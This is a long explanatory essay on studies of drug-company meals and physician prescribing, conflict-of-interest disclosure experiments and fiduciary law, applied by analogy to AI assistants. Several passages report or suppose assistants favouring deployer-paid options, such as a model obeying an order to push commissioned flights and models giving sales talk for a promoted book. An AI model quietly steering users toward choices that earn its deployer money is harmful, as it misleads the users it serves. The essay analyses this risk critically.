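DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for Medicare beneficiaries*, studied 279,669 physicians and 63,524 payments linked to four brand-name drugs. Meals made up 95% of the payments and cost less than $20 on average. For each drug, the researchers compared how often physicians chose it over others in its class, adjusting for specialty, practice setting and overall prescribing volume. Physicians who had received a single meal promoting the drug chose it more often.

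The study reported the differences as odds ratios, which can make them sound larger than they are. Desvenlafaxine, an antidepressant, accounted for 0.6% of prescriptions in its class, so its odds were 0.006/0.994, or 0.0060. The odds ratio after one meal was 2.18. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.0132, which is a share of 1.3% (0.0132/1.0132).

| Drug | Main use | Usual share of its class | Odds ratio after one meal | Implied share | Extra prescriptions per 1,000 |
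|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | High cholesterol | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% | 14 |
| Nebivolol | High blood pressure | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% | 22 |
| Olmesartan | High blood pressure | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% | 8 |
| Desvenlafaxine | Depression | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% | 7 |

The last two columns are approximate, because the usual shares are averages that include physicians who received meals. Desvenlafaxine has the largest odds ratio but gains the fewest prescriptions, because few physicians prescribed it to begin with.

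DeJong and colleagues rightly call their result an association. Drug companies monitor what physicians prescribe and send representatives to the heaviest prescribers, so a physician may get the lunch because of the prescriptions. The dates don't rule this out, because the study counted payments from August to December 2013 but prescriptions from the whole year, so many of the prescriptions came before the meal. Physicians who received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the drugs at still higher rates, but this would also happen if companies bought more lunches for the heaviest prescribers.

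### Companies visit doctors who already prescribe

Targeting can account for most of a gap in prescribing between paid and unpaid physicians. Inoue, Tsugawa and colleagues (2021), in *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin*, studied 145,587 physicians who treated diabetes. In 2016, 51,851 of them received something from the makers of long-acting insulin, usually a meal worth about $15. The researchers paired paid physicians with unpaid ones of the same sex, specialty, experience and type of medical school. In 2017, the paid physicians averaged 134.5 Medicare claims for long-acting insulin and the unpaid ones 76.8.

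The pairing did not account for how many people with diabetes each physician treated. When Inoue and colleagues used the whole sample and adjusted for each physician's total diabetes prescribing in 2016, the difference fell to 3.9 claims. They also found that claims rose by 4.4 from 2016 to 2017 among paid physicians and by 2.0 among the others, a difference of 2.4.

These adjustments may remove too much. Some of these physicians had probably been getting visits from representatives for years, so their prescribing in 2016 would already have reflected earlier lunches. But quoting only the 58 would greatly exaggerate the likely effect of a year of meals.

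In *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with treatments that guidelines discourage or that cost more without working better. They first compared the patients of paid and unpaid oncologists. Then they compared patients of the same oncologist, according to whether the drug's maker had paid the oncologist in the year before each patient's diagnosis.

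| Treatment | Difference between paid and unpaid oncologists | Difference within the same oncologist |
|---|---|---|
| Denosumab, a bone drug, for prostate cancers where guidelines advise against it | +17.5 points | +7.4 points |
| Nab-paclitaxel where cheaper paclitaxel works as well | +7.6 points | +1.7 points |
| Drugs that raise white-cell counts, for patients at low risk of infection | +5.8 points | +0.4 points (could be chance) |
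| A branded drug when a generic or near-copy exists | −4.6 points | +1.2 points (could be chance) |

The result for denosumab is the most troubling. Patients were 7.4 percentage points more likely to get a drug that guidelines advise against when their oncologist had taken money than when the same oncologist had not. The median oncologist who took money had received $63 in the year. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 12.2 points. Some oncologists may also have become interested in the drug before going to a lunch about it.

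### The same doctor before and after a payment

Monthly records make it easier to tell which came first. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2020), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, linked Open Payments to the prescriptions of a random fifth of the patients in Medicare's drug plan from 2013 to 2015. They included all 574 drugs in the plan for which companies had paid physicians. Leaving out a control for payments from rival companies, their model is

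y = βᵣ + δ(physician, drug) + δ(drug, month) + error

Here y is what a physician's patients spend on one drug in one month.

- **δ(physician, drug)** is that physician's usual level for that drug. Including it means that the model compares heavy prescribers with their own past, so their higher spending doesn't count as an effect of the payment.
- **δ(drug, month)** captures whatever happens to the drug everywhere in that month, such as a television campaign.
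- **βᵣ** is the remaining change among paid physicians r months after their first payment, measured against the month before it.

This design is called an event study. β did not drift upwards before the payment, as it would have if companies had timed their visits to reach physicians whose prescribing was already rising. Spending began to rise in the month of the payment and was 5.2% higher on average over the first six months. Over the whole year, it was $17.64 a month higher, or 7.6%, and then returned to about its earlier level. The increase was almost as large when the researchers counted only payments of $20 or less, so a cap on the value of gifts would probably change little.

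The number of patients taking the drug rose by about 0.03 per physician. Since the data cover a fifth of the plan's patients, this amounts to roughly one extra patient for every seven physicians.

That is still enough to make the visits profitable. Carey, Lieber and Miller estimate that a visit costs $213, including $18 for the meal and other gifts. Most of the rest pays for the representative's work. A physician who received a first payment averaged 2.8 payments over the year, which cost the company $596 in total. The extra prescriptions brought in about $3,050 after rebates, or five dollars for every dollar spent. The researchers call this calculation speculative, and it leaves out the cost of making the drugs.

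The study can't isolate the effect of the lunch, because a representative usually came with the food and often came back. The 7.6% is therefore the effect of starting a sales relationship, and the data don't show how much of it would remain if the representative came without food.

Carey, Daly and Li (2024), in *Nothing for Something*, applied the same method to 59 cancer drugs that physicians give by injection or infusion. Spending on the promoted drug rose by 4% over the twelve months after the first payment. The increase again began in the month of the payment and faded within a year. Medicare paid physicians slightly more than the average sales price of such drugs, which gave them a reason to choose expensive ones even without industry payments.

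### Larger estimates from a different method

A before-and-after study may miss much of the effect of a relationship that began years earlier. In *No Free Lunch?*, Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect of the whole relationship, using cardiologists' prescriptions of the cholesterol drugs Lipitor and Crestor in 2011 and 2012. When a region's teaching hospitals restrict gifts and sales visits, drug representatives have less reason to visit the area, so independent cardiologists nearby receive fewer meals for a reason unrelated to which drugs they prefer. The strictness of the hospitals' rules can therefore serve as an instrumental variable, a source of differences in payments that should affect prescribing only through the payments.

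By this method, a relationship that included meals raised the average cardiologist's prescribing of the promoted drug by about a third. The increase was 54% for the cardiologists companies paid and would have been only 8% for the others, so companies seem to know whom they can influence. Meals added about $2,400 to a company's annual profit from the median cardiologist who received them, but would have reduced it by about $1,200 for the median cardiologist who didn't.

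The estimates of a third and 7.6% can both be right. One more lunch may add little to a ten-year-old relationship, and companies promoted Lipitor and Crestor unusually heavily. But the instrumental variable depends on the assumption that physicians near strict hospitals would otherwise prescribe like those elsewhere, which nobody can fully test. The estimate has also changed a great deal with the modelling. An earlier version of the study, *Physician-Industry Interactions* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2018), put the effect at 73%.

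Payments from competing companies cancel out to some extent. Grennan and colleagues estimate that banning meals would have reduced use of the two branded drugs by 19%. This is less than the effect on a single physician because some cardiologists accepted meals from both companies. Across all drugs, though, Carey, Lieber and Miller found that 81% of their paid physician-drug pairs involved payments for only one drug in the class.

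Reviews of the wider literature agree on the direction of the effect. *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017) combined six studies and got an odds ratio of 2.52. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten American studies of painkillers, mostly opioids. In 38 of 44 comparisons, physicians who dealt with the industry prescribed more or generated higher costs. The other six concerned restrictions on marketing and pointed towards less prescribing.

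This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from 44 independent comparisons, because the ten studies used the same federal databases for overlapping years and often counted the same physicians. None of their data are more recent than 2019. The count also covers only the direction of each result, not its size. Gharbia and colleagues could pool only two studies, from which they estimated an extra $4,785 in opioid spending per physician per year, with an interval from about $2,200 to $7,400. They rate the evidence on the amount and cost of prescribing as moderately certain and the evidence on doses as weak.

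### What patients got for the extra spending

Defenders of sales visits say representatives keep busy physicians informed about new drugs and new evidence. If so, more prescribing could be good for patients. Critics such as the physician Marcia Angell have called the payments bribery. Carey, Lieber and Miller looked for signs of harm in two places and found none.

The researchers first looked at five major drugs that lost patent protection, including the antipsychotic Abilify and the painkiller Celebrex. Paid physicians moved their patients to the identical generics at least as quickly as unpaid ones did. A physician who felt loyal to the company might instead have kept patients on the expensive brand.

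This is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass. Companies sharply cut payments as a patent runs out, and state laws allow or even require pharmacists to substitute the generic unless the physician or patient objects. The test also covers only the choice between a branded drug and its own generic. A physician can cost a patient more by choosing a branded drug when a different, older drug in the same class is available as a generic. Grennan and colleagues found this kind of switching with statins, where about 42% of the extra branded prescriptions replaced generics that cost about a seventh as much. Carey, Lieber and Miller also cite a study by Engelberg and colleagues that did find payments shifting physicians from generics to branded versions of the same drug.

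The other test examined whether payments changed how well the prescribed drugs work. For statins, a group of blood-pressure drugs and antipsychotics, the researchers scored each drug using clinical trial results, such as how far it lowers cholesterol, and calculated the average score of each physician's prescriptions. After a payment, the average hardly changed, and the data rule out a fall of more than 0.007 standard deviations. Because each drug has a single score, the test can't show whether individual patients got the right one. But spending rose without a matching rise in average quality, which weakens the claim that the visits mainly educate physicians.

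Carey, Daly and Li found that after a first payment, a physician's total spending on cancer drugs rose by 8.9% and the number of patients treated with them rose by 6.3%. The proportion of patients who died within a year did not fall, even though the newly treated patients were healthier than the existing ones, which should have lowered the death rate. The data rule out a fall of more than 0.74 percentage points.

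The paper overstates this result. It compares the result with the fall of about 2 points that the researchers would expect if the promoted drugs worked as well as they had in trials. But that would require nearly all of a physician's patients to benefit, and a payment changes the treatment of only a few. If a tenth of the patients moved to a drug that cut their risk of death by 3 points, the death rate among all the physician's patients would fall by 0.3 points, well within the range of the main estimate. A second estimate, which adjusts for how ill the patients were, allows a fall of at most 0.2 points. At that limit, each year of healthy life gained through the extra spending would cost about $140,000, above the $100,000 that the researchers treat as the American threshold for good value. In the best case under the unadjusted estimate, it would cost about $37,000, well below that threshold.

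Grennan and colleagues reach the most favourable conclusion about payments, and it depends on how many patients needed statins but weren't getting them. High prices discourage the use of branded drugs, while meals increase it. In their model, meals increased total statin use by about 5%. If physicians had otherwise been prescribing about as many statins as patients needed, the drug companies gained a great deal, consumers lost, and the total effect was slightly negative. If physicians had been prescribing far too few, consumers gained overall because some people who needed a statin got one.

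The researchers chose between these cases by comparing the value implied by actual prescribing with the value of the extra years of life seen in trials. The gap was large enough to put statins in the second case, so they concluded that the payments benefited consumers. The 2018 version emphasised the first case and estimated that consumers lost $190 million, although it noted that the result could reverse if the additional patients really needed the drug.

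Statins are a favourable example because cardiologists' guidelines implied that about 24% more use would have been appropriate, whereas few people would argue that the United States needed more opioid prescriptions. The analysis also compares meals only with no meals, although there are cheaper ways to reach untreated patients. Inoue and colleagues mention "academic detailing", in which educators with nothing to sell visit physicians. These educators could have recommended a generic statin.

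### Gratitude, information or a reminder

The usual psychological explanation for the effect of a small gift is reciprocity: people feel indebted to someone who gives them something, even something as small as a sandwich. This fits the finding that cheap meals work nearly as well as expensive payments, since on this account receiving a gift matters more than its size. But the finding also fits a more mundane explanation, that the meal gets the representative twenty minutes with the physician and the sales talk changes what the physician prescribes. None of these studies could separate the two, because that would require companies to send representatives to randomly chosen physicians with the same talk, with and without lunch.

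Information probably explains part of the effect for new drugs. Carey, Lieber and Miller cite research by Narayanan and colleagues, which found that marketing mainly informs physicians during a drug's first 6 to 14 months and mainly persuades them after that. Information is a poor explanation for Lipitor, which had been on sale for about 15 years when the cardiologists in Grennan's study accepted the lunches. The 2018 version of that study says they probably had very little left to learn from the visits, and suggests that the visits worked as nudges or reminders. The effect also fades within a year, which looks more like a reminder wearing off than like physicians having learned something new.

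Physicians' own accounts are poor evidence of whether marketing affects their prescribing. Brax and colleagues cite surveys in which many physicians said that it did not, or that it affected some of their colleagues but not them. Most may have been sincere, since a physician who prescribes a drug to one extra patient every few years would not notice the change.

### How far the comparison with assistants goes

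None of these studies involved an AI system, so applying them to assistants is an inference. That inference is weakest where it depends on psychology. If reciprocity explains why physicians respond to meals, that explanation does not apply to a language model. The airline's money goes to the deployer, and there is no reason to think the model feels grateful to the airline.

The size of the effect in physicians doesn't carry over to assistants either. A deployer can give an assistant an order, while a drug company can only try to persuade a physician, who could lose a licence and has to face patients. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash usually obeyed such an order and GPT-6.1 Sol barely responded, and the medical data would not have predicted either result.

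Patients also pay less of the price difference than most customers do. Medicare patients paid about $19 out of pocket for a month of statins that cost $75 in total, so neither they nor their physicians had much reason to object to an expensive brand. The customer who buys the $480 flight pays the whole $60 difference and may well notice. Prescribing is a closer comparison for purchases where the buyer can't easily judge the product or see what the alternatives cost, such as insurance.

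The pattern of many small shifts may carry over to AI assistants. Most of the extra prescriptions in these studies were probably defensible individually, since regulators had approved the drug and the patient had the condition. A colleague reading the charts would have found little to object to. Researchers could see the increase only once they had dated payments and the prescriptions of nearly half a million physicians. Assistants also make many close calls, such as between flights that leave twenty minutes apart or hotels on the same street. If an assistant decided slightly more of these in favor of the option that earns its deployer more, each answer could still look reasonable.

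Evidence from Wu and colleagues counts against this. Most of the models they tested hardly responded to the size of the commission when told the exact amount, so a weak incentive may not influence an assistant the way a cheap lunch influences a physician. It could still influence the people who run the assistant. Suppose a travel company tries two versions of its prompt every month and keeps whichever earns more. After two years, the assistant could favour the airline that pays the higher commission although nobody had decided that it should, and the staff could deny any bias as sincerely as the physicians in the surveys.

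Small shifts are also more attractive to a deployer because they are cheaper to produce. A drug company has to win over physicians one at a time and return within the year, and for most of the cardiologists it had left alone, a visit would not have earned back its cost. A deployer can change every conversation at once by editing one line of a prompt, and the change lasts until someone deletes the line.

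## What happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest

Lawmakers and professional bodies often require advisers to disclose payments like these, partly because disclosure requires little else to change. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose a conflict, and that the people they advised made larger mistakes. Disclosure has worked better in experiments where advisers could refuse the conflict of interest.

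### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in full. The researchers divided 147 students into estimators and advisers. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. An adviser wrote down a suggested value, and an estimator read it before guessing.

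Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a bigger error, and nothing if they were more than $5 out. The researchers paid advisers in one of three ways:

- **Shared interest.** The adviser earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and the estimator knew this.
- **Hidden conflict.** The adviser earned more the further the guess was above the true value, up to $5.50. The estimator did not know.
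- **Disclosed conflict.** The pay was the same as with a hidden conflict, but a note in large bold type under the advice explained it.

| Average per jar | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
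| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

After reading the note disclosing the conflict, estimators guessed $6.02 below the advice, compared with $3.35 below it when the conflict was hidden. But advisers had raised their suggestions by $4.00, so the extra $2.67 discount was too small to offset the added exaggeration.

The average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, because the jars held $18.16 on average and people tended to guess too low. But individual guesses were further from the correct values than without disclosure, probably because some people discounted the advice heavily and others hardly at all. The increases in exaggeration and error are unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in earnings are less certain, with p-values of 0.052 for estimators and 0.07 for advisers.

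In a second experiment, 261 people advised on or estimated the prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, a task that people were better at. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each pair worked together for four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers suggested an average of about $204,000 when the pair had shared interests, $236,000 when the adviser had a hidden conflict and $255,000 when the conflict was disclosed. This time estimators' discounting of the advice was statistically significant and tended to make their guesses more accurate, but Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings much as it had before.

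### Why advisers exaggerate and listeners discount too little

One explanation for the worse advice is moral licensing. An adviser who would normally feel guilty about misleading someone may feel that exaggerating is acceptable once the other person has been warned. Another is that advisers exaggerate strategically to offset the discount they expect. An adviser who wants the listener to guess $22, and expects them to take off $4, will suggest $26. Both explanations predict higher suggestions after disclosure, so the coin experiment can't separate them. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later studies that examined both.

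Listeners find it harder to correct for an adviser's bias than advocates of disclosure suppose. They may know that an adviser earns more from a high guess, but not whether to take off $2 or $10. People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it, which psychologists call anchoring. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, then about 281 million, after showing them a number 50% too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the number came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. Answers moved strongly towards the number, and the warnings made no significant difference.

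### Trusting advice less and following it more

In the coin experiment, people never met their advisers. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) studied what happens when they do. The researchers recruited 240 people at a truck parked in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a chooser. The chooser picked one of two dice lotteries with small prizes, such as gift cards and chocolate bars. In a pilot, 98% of people preferred lottery A.

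Most advisers had a conflict of interest, because they could win a prize themselves only if the chooser picked B. Some of them had to write this on the form they gave the chooser, ending with "it is in my interest that you choose die B". Choosers saw both lists of prizes, so they could tell that B was worse.

When the adviser had no conflict, 7% of choosers picked B. The share was 42% when the adviser had a hidden conflict and 76% when the conflict was disclosed. Among people whose conflicted adviser had recommended B, disclosure lowered trust from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. Their discomfort at the idea of refusing rose from 2.57 to 3.14.

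Sah and colleagues compare hearing an adviser disclose a conflict of interest to meeting a beggar. Once both people know that the adviser gains from one choice, the disclosure works as a request, and refusing feels unkind. A later paper, *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018), adds that people also worry that rejecting the advice will signal distrust of the adviser.

Disclosure had a similar effect with larger prizes, raising the share who picked B from 30% to 75%. When the adviser knew something about the prizes that the chooser didn't, disclosure raised the share from 55% to 82%. Several changes to the procedure reduced the pressure.

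| Change to the procedure | Picked B when the adviser disclosed and watched | Picked B after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A note from the researchers disclosed the conflict instead | 75% | 53% |
| The same, and the note said the adviser knew about it | 77% | 60% |
| The same, but the note said the adviser did not know | 77% | 43% |
| The chooser decided after the adviser had left | 71% | 42% |
| The chooser could change the decision after the adviser had left | 71% | 41% |

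Privacy reduced the harm from disclosure but did not eliminate it. Among people who decided alone, 12% picked B when the conflict was hidden and 42% when it was disclosed. Some of this increase may be kindness, since choosers learned from the disclosure that a stranger would get nothing unless they picked B. Sah and colleagues doubt this explanation, because choosers in the first experiment liked their advisers slightly less after disclosure and were less pleased with their choice. Kindness would still explain the private decisions better than embarrassment does, and choosers give up little by being kind when the prizes are this small.

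The experiment found only weak evidence of moral licensing. Advisers recommended B 88% of the time when they had to disclose and 77% when they did not, but the difference could be due to chance. Advisers whose chooser picked B could then roll for either set of prizes. Of those who had disclosed, 62% took the better lottery for themselves, compared with 33% of those who had not. Sah and colleagues suggest that the advisers who had not disclosed were trying to persuade themselves that they had not misled anyone.

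Sah and colleagues cite other laboratory experiments in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers faced sanctions, or dealt with the same person repeatedly and had a reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, argue that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that many of the experiments favourable to disclosure make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Patients don't have that clue when their doctor sincerely believes in a promoted drug.

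### What changed after the Sunshine Act

Open Payments implements the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which Congress passed in 2010. Companies must report the value, type and purpose of each payment or gift of $10 or more to a physician or teaching hospital, and they face fines if they don't. The public has been able to search the data since September 2014, about a year after reporting began. Because the duty to report falls on the companies, patients will usually learn of a payment only if they look it up or somebody tells them.

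Disclosure laws have had mixed effects on industry payments to physicians. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) tracked four large drug companies from 2012 to 2019, using Massachusetts and Minnesota as a comparison because both already had disclosure laws. In the average neighbouring state, the number of physicians receiving meals fell by nearly 890 a year more than it did in Massachusetts or Minnesota. The main analysis found no clear effect on travel payments. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons*, however, found that orthopaedic surgeons received more payments after the Act, mostly food and drink, though the median payment was smaller. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2017) found that the heaviest prescribers kept their high consulting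 and speaking fees.

*From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025) concludes that, of four state laws that preceded the federal one, only the strict law in Massachusetts worked, cutting travel payments by 44%. The evidence is thin. After the federal law took effect, travel payments fell 44% further in Maryland than in Massachusetts, and the researchers infer that payments in Massachusetts had already fallen. The comparison covers two states over four years. The equivalent figures for Maine and Minnesota, whose laws the paper says had negligible impact, work out at 46% and 51%, but they were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

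Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, found that prescriptions of both branded and generic drugs fell after Massachusetts introduced its disclosure law, according to a research summary by Cheng and colleagues. Physicians therefore seem to have prescribed less overall rather than switched from brands to generics. Chao and Larkin, in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, found that the reductions came mainly from physicians who had prescribed a lot of brand-name drugs. But the law also banned some gifts, which may account for part of the change. A study of Maine and West Virginia, whose laws were weaker, found almost no effect on brand-name prescribing.

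In 2021 the Sunshine Act began to cover nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other clinicians. In *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026) used data on 1.25 million clinicians to compare the newly covered group's prescribing with that of physicians. They estimate that the expansion raised the generic share of the newly covered group's prescriptions by 0.23 percentage points, or about two prescriptions per thousand. This estimate depends on statistical adjustments, including one for the groups' different earlier trends. In the raw figures, the generic share rose more among physicians (2.58 points) than among the newly covered clinicians (2.27 points).

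### Patients who learn about the money

The best test of disclosing conflicts directly to patients is a randomised trial at a large American academic hospital. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) studied 1,903 patients who had appointments with physicians earning more than $20,000 a year from industry. Some patients received reminder letters that disclosed the payments, and some of these letters also explained the risks or benefits of such ties. The other patients' letters did not mention the payments.

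Patients who received the disclosure knew more about their physician's finances afterwards, but were no more likely to miss or cancel the appointment. Among the 68% of eligible patients who answered a survey, trust in the physician and the hospital did not differ significantly either. Explaining the risks made no difference. Attendance is a limited measure, though, because a patient can keep an appointment and still question a prescription.

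Nationwide publication of industry payments to physicians may have affected trust more broadly. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, which followed 1,388 American adults through repeated surveys, linked publication to lower trust in people's own physicians, whether or not they knew that those physicians had taken money. If publication caused the drop, physicians who had taken no money also lost trust.

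### When advisers can turn the money down

Advisers in the coin and lottery experiments could not avoid the conflict, whereas a physician can decline a lunch. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested whether having that choice matters. Advisers knew how many dots were filled in on a grid of 900, while the people they advised saw only nine of the 900. The person advised earned $5 for a guess within 10 dots of the true number. An adviser with a conflict earned $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high.

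In the first experiment every adviser had the conflict. In the others they could refuse it and earn $5 for an accurate guess instead.

| Experiment | Disclosure | Advisers with a conflict | Average exaggeration | Accurate guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict unavoidable | No | 100% | 29 dots | 27% |
| Conflict unavoidable | Yes | 100% | 92 dots | 13% |
| Adviser could refuse | No | 63% | 62 dots | 14% |
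| Adviser could refuse | Yes | 33% | 8 dots | 35% |
| Repeat with other participants | No | 39% | 57 dots | 30% |
| Repeat with other participants | Yes | 16% | 23 dots | 51% |

When advisers could not refuse a conflict of interest, disclosing it more than halved the accuracy of the people they advised, though this result was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.08). Disclosure clearly improved accuracy when advisers could refuse the conflict, because fewer of them then had one. When the experiment was repeated, advisers who accepted the conflict exaggerated by about 145 dots whether or not they had to disclose it.

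Most advisers who refused the conflict of interest gave ethical reasons. Refusing cost them money in the second experiment, where advisers who accepted the conflict earned $1.54 more on average, but giving up that amount is easier than it would be for a company to give up its advertising business.

The repeat also included a group of advisers who could choose whether to disclose. Only 23% took the conflict, and every adviser who refused it said so. But the researchers told people whenever an adviser chose not to disclose, and outside a laboratory people can easily miss this. Sah and Loewenstein point to films that studios release without first showing them to critics. These films earn more than films with bad reviews because some moviegoers don't take the missing reviews as a bad sign.

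Chao and Larkin found signs of the same response among Massachusetts physicians. Prescribing changed before the state released any data, so patients and administrators could not have been reacting to the published payments. Some physicians may have changed their behaviour to avoid looking biased. Similarly, Sah and Loewenstein note that many medical schools adopted stricter rules on conflicts after a student association began grading their policies.

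Disclosure can also be useful when patients ignore it, because other people read the data. Before the federal Open Payments database existed, the news organisation ProPublica compiled about 3.5 million payments, worth nearly $4 billion, from reports that legal settlements had required 17 drug companies to publish. Cheng and colleagues relied on those records to measure payments made before the Sunshine Act. The large studies linking meals to prescriptions depend on Open Payments. A regulator or hospital can act on such findings even if no patients look up their doctors, but it has to be willing to do more than publish data.

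### Which effects could carry over to an assistant

People's tendency to discount biased advice too little is the effect most likely to carry over to AI assistants, because it depends on the listener. The students in the anchoring experiment followed a suggested figure without meeting its supposed source. The bookshop experiment fits this pattern, since a "Sponsored" label and a warning made no clear difference to how many shoppers chose a promoted book. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers could even take a blogger's written disclosure as a sign of expertise and find the blogger more persuasive, though this effect weakened when they stopped to think about the disclosure.

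Moral licensing is harder to apply to a language model, because the model may not feel any guilt that a disclosure could relieve. The models in the bookshop experiment gave nearly the same sales talk with the label as without it. This is only weak evidence that licensing doesn't affect models, because the researchers had already told them to persuade, which left them little room to push harder. But the people who write the system prompt can feel guilt. A manager who would hesitate to favour the airline with the $480 flight might feel comfortable doing it once a notice says that the site earns commissions. None of these experiments tested the people who set up an assistant.

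Strategic exaggeration doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. If a commission notice reduces bookings, a travel company can try several versions of its assistant's prompt and keep the one that restores them. The notice would still be accurate, but the advice around it would be more one-sided, though this too is untested.

Embarrassment should matter less when users are alone with a screen and can close it without disappointing anyone. But the deployer can disclose its financial interest in words that also ask for a favour, such as "Booking this flight helps keep our service free", and the assistant can repeat them to every customer without awkwardness. In the lottery experiments, disclosure raised the share of people who picked the worse option even when they decided in private. It is unknown whether people would make the same sacrifice for a company as for a stranger they had just met.

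A deployer can refuse a conflict of interest even though its assistant can't. Anthropic's decision to carry no advertising resembles the choice of the advisers who turned down the conflict and disclosed that they had. Those advisers could not lie about their pay, because the researchers controlled the disclosure. Under the Sunshine Act, drug and device makers must report their payments to doctors or risk a fine. But a travel company's commissions are usually set in confidential contracts, so a customer who reads that its assistant has no sponsors has to take the company's word for it.

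## How medical law and ethics limit a doctor's financial interests

Disclosure leaves the patient to decide what to do about a doctor's financial interest. American law also forbids some interests. For example, paying a doctor for prescribing a drug to a Medicare patient is a crime. In January 2020, a software company admitted breaking the same law by taking nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to influence what its product recommended to doctors. Courts have been much less willing to let patients sue their doctors for disloyalty.

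### In what sense a doctor is a fiduciary

A fiduciary has undertaken to act for someone else and must put that person's interests first. *Why Physicians Are Fiduciaries for Their Patients* (Mehlman, 2015) explains why this duty suits medicine. Patients know far less than their doctors and may be too ill to protect themselves. They can check a recommendation by getting a second opinion, but that uses money they need for treatment. A legal duty of loyalty reduces the need to check.

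A doctor's fiduciary duty matters most when the doctor is disloyal but the patient isn't harmed. Suppose a drug company pays a doctor $5,000 to choose its drug, which works as well as the alternatives. The patient would get nothing in a malpractice case, which requires proof that the care fell below the accepted standard and caused harm. In a case for breach of fiduciary duty, the patient has to prove only that the doctor had a conflict of interest. The doctor must then prove that they acted loyally, and may have to hand over the $5,000 if they can't.

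Many American courts call doctors fiduciaries but disagree about what follows legally. Mehlman counts three states, Alabama, Delaware and Minnesota, where courts have said that doctors are not fiduciaries. Courts in at least ten others have treated claims of disloyalty as no different from malpractice claims. Hall (2019), in *Fiduciary Principles in Health Care*, also finds no agreement on the label's exact legal consequences.

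The patients in *D.A.B. v. Brown* (1997) lost because the Minnesota Court of Appeals treated their lawsuit as a malpractice case. A Minneapolis doctor had prescribed a growth hormone to more than 200 patients, at up to $30,000 a year each, and the distributor admitted paying the doctor to send it business. The court agreed that a doctor's advice should be free of self-serving financial considerations, but malpractice law required the patients to sue within two years and show actual harm. They had missed the deadline, and they did not claim that the hormone was the wrong treatment. Minnesota also had a law against taking such payments, but only the state medical board could enforce it.

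The law professor Marc Rodwin argues that courts hold doctors to fiduciary standards for only a few purposes, such as keeping secrets and obtaining consent, and hardly ever over money. Mehlman replies that Rodwin offered little support for this claim and that other scholars repeated it uncritically. Mehlman may be right that the law should treat doctors as full fiduciaries, but the court decisions Mehlman lists suggest that Rodwin described what courts do fairly well. In many states, a patient would lose a lawsuit against a doctor who took money but provided acceptable care.

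### A doctor who profited from a patient's cells

*Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990) is the leading case on telling patients about a doctor's financial interest. John Moore had leukaemia, and in 1976 David Golde, a doctor at the university's Los Angeles hospital, recommended removing Moore's spleen. According to Moore, Golde had already arranged to use parts of it for research. Over the next seven years, Moore travelled from Seattle several times to give blood and other samples because he believed his health required it.

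Golde used Moore's cells to develop a cell line, a culture that can keep reproducing, and the university patented it. A biotechnology company agreed to pay Golde and the university at least $330,000 over three years, and Golde acquired the rights to 75,000 of its shares.

The Supreme Court of California had to decide only whether Moore could sue, so it assumed that these allegations were true. It held that doctors who seek consent for a procedure must disclose any personal research or financial interest that may affect their medical judgment. The operation had improved Moore's condition, but the court reasoned that a patient would still want to know whether something other than their health had influenced the recommendation.

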